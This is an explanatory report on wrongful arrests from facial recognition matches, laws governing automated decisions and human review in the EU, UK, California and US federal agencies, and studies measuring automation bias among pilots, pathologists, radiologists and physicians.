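In Robert Dillon's case, the police did check, and then sought a warrant anyway. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used a mobile phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then ran a face recognition search with pictures that the ACLU believes were these photographs. On 15 December, it told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that they showed a "93% match" to Dillon. The warrant application included this figure unchanged, although a similarity score is not a probability.

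Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, in Fort Myers. The ACLU's complaint, which gives his side of the case, describes what followed:

- On 15 December O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who denied everything. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
- On 10 January 2024 the restaurant's manager looked at six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had been busy with her duties during the incident. She had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer.
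- On 12 January an analyst searched licence plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles. No camera in the county had recorded either of them on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant. He left out the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the plate search.

The plate search did not prove Dillon innocent, because he could have travelled in another car or missed the cameras. The manager's remark was stronger evidence of his innocence, since a man who lives 300 miles from a restaurant is unlikely to be one of its regulars. The culprit also appeared to have ordered in advance, probably through an account with a name or payment card attached. According to the ACLU, the police never asked McDonald's for that information.

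Police arrested Dillon in August. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day, as Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports.

Jacksonville Beach had a rule throughout that a face match is only a lead. A general order from April 2022 calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and directs officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", but it doesn't specify what they must check before seeking a warrant or what they must tell the judge. More generally, a rule that requires further support for a match gives officers a reason to look for evidence that agrees with it, but doesn't require anyone to look for evidence that the match is wrong.

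Some officers explain away evidence against a match. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had barred. Killinger was carrying a driving licence that showed he was not that man. The arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state's licensing department might have been part of a conspiracy, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A detective later watched video of the barred man and saw that he and Killinger were different people.

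### When the match is correct and the suspect is innocent

Police can also arrest the wrong man when facial recognition correctly identifies the person in a photograph. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket manager whom it calls Nick. An undercover officer in Jacksonville had posed online as a 13-year-old girl, and a man who tried to meet her sent photographs from Nick's Facebook page, pretending they were of himself. The software identified Nick correctly, and deputies arrested him at work. He spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

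The deputies needed to know who controlled the account, and the evidence for that would have come from the dating app or an internet provider. A more accurate algorithm or a better examiner would not have helped Nick. A line-up would have made things worse, because the officer would have recognised his face from the photographs.

### What the count of 15 leaves out

The ACLU's figure of 15 dates from mid-2026. It was 14 when Yu and Wessler added Kimberlee Williams in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The July complaint does not name Nick, whose case became public in September.

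The count includes only arrests that became public, often years later. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in 2021, and his case was first reported in 2025. The count may never include people who plead guilty to a crime they did not commit, or people who never learn that a face search led the police to them. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, said the software had identified the wrong man, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge the match.

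The figure of 15 also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches American police run or how many correct arrests follow. It does show that the rule has failed repeatedly and in similar ways.

Some courts are requiring prosecutors to disclose facial recognition searches. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must tell defendants when police used facial recognition. Prosecutors must also hand over every version of the probe image, the name of the software and any other candidates it returned, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. A defence lawyer who can see the other candidates can ask why the police chose the defendant. But disclosure comes after the arrest, when the defendant may already be in jail.

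### Two lawsuits, two results

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. In August 2024 a man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence using a false Texas driving licence. Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition, which linked it to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio lived in Nebraska. Pictures filed in the case show that he and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but had different head shapes, features and skin tones.

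The court issued the warrant after Kilmer said that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that the two men matched. He did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the fullest account of the ruling, prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

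Meredith ruled that the US Constitution does not permit an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to arresting a passer-by on the advice of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that no earlier case forbade relying on facial recognition alone, but Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would have known that doing so was wrong.

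The ruling is narrow. At this stage the judge had to accept Osorio's version of events, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may still win immunity once the court has considered the evidence. The claim also depends heavily on what Kilmer kept from the court, so the ruling does not settle cases where a detective discloses the search and adds a line-up.

An earlier case in Detroit suggests that such a detective would be safer. Police there arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a line-up. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. The judge, Judith Levy, acknowledged in her opinion that a witness is likely to select a false match from a line-up, but she dismissed the suit against the officer who prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against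 Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

Together, the two rulings give officers a good reason to be honest with the judge who issues the warrant. They give officers a much weaker reason to look for evidence that the suspect is innocent, because an officer who never looks for it has none to leave out of the warrant application.

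### Detroit closes the gap

Robert Williams sued Detroit, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and adopted rules to prevent the sequence of steps that had led to his arrest. Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up or other visual identification. Before a line-up is held, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match already points to the suspect. Indiana has a similar law on line-ups.

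The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors and a review of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

In 2025 Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches, one of which produced a lead. With so few searches, an absence of new wrongful arrests would be weak evidence that the rules work. The number may be low because the rules discourage investigators from running a search when they have nothing else to go on, which could be one way the rules prevent wrongful arrests. It could also leave unsolved some crimes that more searches would have solved, but nobody has measured this.

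Most forces have not gone as far. Under a 2024 Maryland law, a match cannot establish probable cause, and Anne Arundel County now requires officers to investigate further. But the county does not say whether a detective's own comparison of two photographs counts. The ACLU has asked the county to adopt Detroit's wording.

### The case for the tool

Police argue that these arrests were failures of detective work, and in a sense they were. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, calls them "a people problem". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said in 2025 that he would "probably kick" a detective out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. His office's case against Richardson followed in 2026.

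Facial recognition can produce a name when investigators have none. Before the face search in Dillon's case, O'Connell had looked through booking photographs and the local sex offender register without success. New York police have used facial recognition since 2011 to investigate robberies, assaults and shootings, and to identify dead people and people with memory loss. A bad lead does little harm if someone checks it before the arrest.

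The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after using live facial recognition, and nearly all its alerts were correct. This is good evidence for live searches of a watchlist, but little evidence about database searches like the one that led to Dillon. People on a watchlist are already wanted, and an officer who stops a passer-by can ask for a name and identification within minutes. In a database search, the match itself makes someone a suspect, and that person may first hear of it when police arrive with a warrant.

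Opponents think that no rule can make face recognition safe enough. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants police to stop using it, and at least 20 American jurisdictions have banned it. The known cases do not settle that argument, since they include only the failures. But checking time cards or bank records, or asking about an alibi, would have prevented most of these arrests without a ban.

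### Remove the match

A detective, prosecutor or judge can test a case by setting aside the match and asking what evidence still connects the suspect to the crime. Any identification that depends on the same facial resemblance must also be set aside. Evidence the police found by following the lead can still count if it would probably have been different had the match been wrong.

| Evidence found after the match | What it adds once the match is gone |
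|---|---|
| A detective or colleague thinks the photographs look alike | Nothing, because this is the same resemblance |
| A witness picks the suspect from a line-up | Little, unless other evidence already pointed to the suspect |
| The suspect has a criminal record | Little, especially if the database holds only arrest photographs |
| The suspect lives near the scene | A little, but so do many other people |
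| A phone, payment or plate record places the suspect at the scene | A great deal |
| The suspect has the stolen goods | A great deal |

In Dillon's case, nothing in the warrant application would have passed this test. The case against Kimberlee Williams would have been reduced to old arrests for bad cheques in other states. Nick's case also fails the test, even though the match was correct, because no evidence connected him to the account that sent the photographs.

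The test will sometimes prevent the arrest of a guilty person. A robbery victim may have seen the robber's face clearly and nothing else, and the software may have identified the right man. Under Detroit's rules, the police could not arrest him on that evidence, however certain the victim was. They would need further evidence, such as his phone having been near the scene or the victim's wallet being in his house, or they would have to leave the case open.

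## When must a person decide, and what counts as real involvement?

Detroit's rules for face matches leave the decision to people, since an officer has to ask for a warrant and a judge has to grant it. Software makes many other decisions with no person involved. A bank's software can refuse a loan in seconds, and an employer's can reject an applicant before anyone has opened the application.

Legislators have tried to involve people in these decisions in two ways. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California restrict decisions made by software alone. An organisation can avoid these restrictions by involving a person, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The EU AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies apply whether or not a person is involved, and require a competent reviewer among other safeguards.

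### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

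An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

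The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

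The court rejected that defence. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated this one automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

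The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to Article 22 decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have supplied it because banks generally do not know how the score works.

The court interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A company in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if one of the article's exceptions applies.

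Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one bank buys it and only as information when another does. The company that calculates the score may not know which, since it does not see how its customers use it.

The court did not set a figure for how strongly a bank must draw on the score. A good test is to compare refusal rates for people just below the bank's cut-off and people just above it, who should be alike in most other respects. If the bank refuses 95% of those just below and 15% of those just above, the score is determining the outcome. If it refuses 55% and 45%, the outcome depends mostly on other things. This is a better test than the refusal rate among low scorers alone, because careful staff might find missed payments in those applicants'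 files and refuse them for that reason.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to change it, as long as the score determines the result in practice. On that reading, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by letting a loan officer override the score.

### The proposed change to Article 22

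In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same criticism.

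The member states' first compromise draft left out the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second draft, from April 2026, which kept the "prohibition with limited exemptions" but made the exception for contracts easier to use. An organisation would not have to show that only software could make the decision, so a lender could call automation necessary for its loan contracts even if its staff could decide every application by hand.

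The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two will follow, and until they finish, Article 22 applies as it did in the SCHUFA case.

### The British version: decide first, review on request

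The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

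The larger change is that organisations may make more decisions without a person. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. An employer in Manchester can now let software reject applicants even if the decision fits none of the old exceptions. The employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

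An organisation still generally cannot use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to automate a significant decision unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. It also cannot automate a significant decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the 2025 Act approves in advance.

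The new safeguards depend on people using them. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 50 of them ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only those 50 errors. Under the EU rule, by contrast, an employer that could not use an exception would have needed a person to consider every applicant before rejecting them.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains how the regulator intends to apply the new law. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May. It will withdraw its older guidance once it finishes the new version, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

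As Inside Privacy summarises the draft, a reviewer must take an active part and have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the software does not count as involvement, because the designer's work ends before any real case arises and cannot influence a particular result. The law does not cover some automatic results, such as a till declining a type of payment card because a manager has set it to do so.

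Whether a decision is significant can also depend on the person it affects. Freezing a bank account might inconvenience one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. In the ICO's view, an organisation that cannot reliably tell these customers apart should give all of them the safeguards.

Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment that drew on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their software as supporting human decisions, but the ICO found that often nobody was meaningfully involved and the tools in effect determined who went forward. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most, so the problem may be worse among other employers.

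A recruiter who has an hour to confirm the rejection of 300 low-ranked applicants has 12 seconds for each, enough to read a score and click but not to read a CV. Even if the recruiter is well trained and free to reinstate anyone, and the employer can truthfully say that a person rejected every applicant, it would be hard to call that involvement meaningful.

### California's three conditions

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology include a binding definition of human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, completed the regulations in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

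The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
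- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business that does not meet all three conditions must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. There are also exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work allocation decisions.

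The recruiter with 12 seconds per applicant would fail the second condition, despite meeting the other two. This makes the Californian test more useful than one that covers only authority. An investigator could check the second condition with fairly ordinary evidence, such as whether the recruiter opened the CVs and for how long.

But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still defer to the software. The rules do not require the other information to be independent evidence. In the earlier benefits example, the caseworker looked beyond the flag and noticed that the claimant had moved house, but the model had already used that information. The rules also do not require anyone to check whether the review ever changes a result.

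An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer treats as a key factor. The agency dropped this wording in 2025, after businesses complained about the scope of the rules. It was close to the SCHUFA test, which depends on how much the output influences the result. Under the final wording, the test is instead what the reviewer knows, reads and can change.

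A bank whose loan officers read every file but refuse nearly everyone with a low score could therefore fall outside California's rules. In the EU, the company that supplied the score might still be making an automated decision. The EU approach is harder to evade but harder to apply, because someone has to work out what the bank would have done with a different score, whereas a business can check California's conditions before it makes any decisions.

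### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In particular, the provider must enable the people assigned to this work to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
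- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and gives the alerts to an untrained temp would break the law even if the provider had done everything right.

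Article 26 also prohibits police from relying solely on facial recognition of recorded footage when they make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. As with the American rules on face matches, a line-up could provide the second basis for the decision.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric systems, which identify people from a distance. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

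The value of the second check depends on how independent it is. Suppose that each of two officers would wrongly accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9%. But some lookalikes fool most people. If half the false matches were close lookalikes and half were poor ones, and each officer accepted 55% of the close ones and 5% of the poor ones, both would accept about 15%. If the second officer always followed the first, both would accept 30%, the same as with one officer.

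The word "separately" matters because an earlier verdict sways people who compare faces. The second officer should not know what the first decided, and ideally neither should know the system's score. Requiring both officers to agree could also lose correct matches, up to 19% of them if each officer confirmed 90%.

EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. These authorities are the most likely to use such systems to detain people or turn them away.

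None of these duties applies yet. The Act as passed in 2024 would have started them in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit, policing and access to public services. In June 2026 the EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, will remain the main EU limit on systems that score job applicants until December 2027.

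### Why adding a reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a person will always make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider must assess before selling the system. If the system is high-risk, the provider must make human oversight possible.

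Under the draft, the Commission would also assess several tools as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, including when software agents coordinate the steps. A provider could not avoid this by selling separate tools to read CVs, score them and draft rejections.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One exemption covers a system that looks for patterns in past decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could lead the reviewer to follow such a system anyway. Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, and no authority has to approve the assessment before the system goes on sale.

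The objection is sound, but it applies to a limited range of systems. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a provider could not use Article 6(3) for a tool that scores applicants or predicts who will default. The gap matters more for software that checks the consistency of completed work, for example by flagging grades that depart from a teacher's earlier pattern.

### American federal agencies

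The United States has no general federal equivalent to Article 22, but the government restricts its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and government services. As under the EU guidelines, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

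Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor how well the system works, train the people who operate it, and arrange suitable human oversight and accountability. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place and required them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply.

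An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, for example if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Small pilots can also be exempt. People generally cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it is an instruction from one part of the government to others.

The phrase "principal basis" raises the same difficulty as "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment. An agency could describe a risk score as one of six factors and conclude that it was not the principal one, even if the other five rarely changed the result.

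| Rule | When it applies | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions, including a score on which others draw strongly | Can take the decision outside the rule, unless the output determines it anyway |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rule, if the involvement is meaningful |
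| California | Significant decisions without human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rule, if the reviewer meets all three conditions |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Does not change the classification; deployers must assign one |
| US, M-25-21 | Outputs that are a principal basis for high-impact federal decisions | Does not change the classification; agencies must arrange oversight |

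A deployer may have to satisfy several of these rules at once. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because a trained and well-informed loan officer might follow the score almost every time.

### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier welcome this but criticise Article 14 for requiring only that operators can "remain aware" of the bias. A provider could decide that adding a paragraph to the manual is enough to comply.

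They also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the right ones. Research links automation bias to the screen's design and the information on it, which the provider controls. It also links the bias to workload, task complexity, tiredness, training and whether operators have to answer for results, most of which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's article. In the recruitment example, the recruiter would still have only 12 seconds per applicant, whatever warning the provider gave.

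Officers had received a warning in most of the known American wrongful arrests, which supports the view that warnings are not enough. But those officers may have thought that a line-up was proper corroboration, so the cases do not clearly show whether awareness reduces the bias.

The criticism is weaker when the Act is read as a whole. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and the rest of its list covers design, since providers must make the output interpretable and the system stoppable. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" could well include enough time. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour an interpretation that requires deployers to also deal with the causes they control. No court has ruled on this yet, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

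Enforcement may be the bigger problem. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the operator might have made the same mistake without the system's output. An investigator would need to review many decisions, or have an expert examine the working conditions and check the time stamps for signs of haste.

It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which misses the target. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 100%. The provider's target is not enough to determine whether the reviewer should have overruled the tool, because the employer has to follow discrimination law, which does not reduce to a single ratio.

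The Act also mentions only the risk that operators rely too much on a system's outputs, not the risk that they reject correct ones. A provider worried about liability could design a system that encourages operators to reject its outputs, including correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier think that legislators may have deliberately preferred human mistakes to mistakes that shift power to machines. Wrongly rejecting an output would still harm the person who loses a correct diagnosis or a deserved loan.

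### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the operator.

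Experiments can test the claim about people's abilities, and the results vary with the task and the kind of output. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected a system if the agency could not have promised human oversight.

*State v. Loomis* fits Green's argument well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred judges from using the risk scores until someone had validated the tool on the state's population, but it relied on warnings and each judge's discretion instead. The employers in the ICO's recruitment report also fit, because calling the software "decision support" let them overlook safeguards they probably needed.

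In SCHUFA, by contrast, the company argued that lenders made the decisions, but the court focused on how much the score influenced those decisions. The outcome suggests that a promise of human judgement does not always protect a system from scrutiny, though the ruling came five years after OQ's complaint.

Green's objection applies most strongly to laws whose rules no longer cover a decision once a person reviews it. It applies less strongly to the AI Act and M-25-21, which require testing whether or not anyone reviews the output. Under the AI Act, a provider cannot justify an inaccurate high-risk system merely because a person checks it.

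Review has purposes besides catching a model's errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain circumstances that were not in the data, and needs a person with the power to act on them. Green does not propose removing people from these decisions, but before an agency adopts a system, he would have it justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

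This would be more demanding than the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A cheaper version would test only the decisions that can do the most harm. For example, before a benefits office suspends payments because of fraud flags, it could give caseworkers old cases with known answers and count how many wrong flags they accept.

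## How often do people accept wrong outputs, and why?

Psychologists began testing whether people accept wrong automated outputs in the 1990s, starting with pilots. Airlines had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, but Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the automation was also causing new errors. They named this effect automation bias in 1996. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues attributed it to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot who waits for a warning light instead of reading the instruments will miss a problem if the light fails to come on.

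### Counting the errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the right response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

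Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although the gauges and map in front of them showed the mistake.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation can therefore have good reason to keep a system even if it finds automation bias among its staff.

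People miss things even without a machine's help, so a count of omission errors means little unless it is compared with the count from an unaided group, as in Skitka's study. She didn't need that comparison for commission errors, because only students with the aid could follow a false instruction. Medical studies do need it for commission errors, because a doctor can reach the wrong diagnosis alone.

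A stricter method is to ask people for a judgement before they see the output and again afterwards:

**Reversal rate = correct judgements changed to match a wrong output / correct judgements followed by a wrong output**

Suppose a doctor makes 400 diagnoses with a model's help. In 80 of them the doctor is right at first and the model is wrong, and the doctor switches to the model's answer in 12 of those 80. The reversal rate is 15% (12 of 80), but the 12 reversals are only 3% of all 400 diagnoses. Studies report both kinds of figure, sometimes under the same name.

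In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again at least two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the model's side of 25%. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

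The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560) and compares it with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 include many cases in which the model was right or the expert was already wrong, so the expert could not have switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one. If the expert was right at first and the model wrong in, say, 140 cases, the rate among those cases would be 27%.

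The time between the two rounds could make the effect look larger than it is. An expert who estimates 27% for a sample one month may estimate 23% the next without seeing a model's output. Nobody in the study repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. On average, the aided estimates were about two percentage points closer to the truth than the unaided ones.

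### Radiologists with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, reported a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for ten practice images and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

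| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The groups were small, so the estimated differences between them are rough. The figures also don't measure how often cancer was missed, because a wrong rating could be too high or too low.

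Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, and the fall of 60 points overstates the harm from wrong advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Other medical research suggests a smaller effect. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. A doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice.

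*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when a system missed a cancer. Sánchez nevertheless considers the evidence of harm weaker than the evidence of benefit. Randomised trials have shown that doctors detect more with AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. The studies showing harm are smaller or less well controlled, and do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

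### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians trained to evaluate AI output still accept its errors. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

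Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

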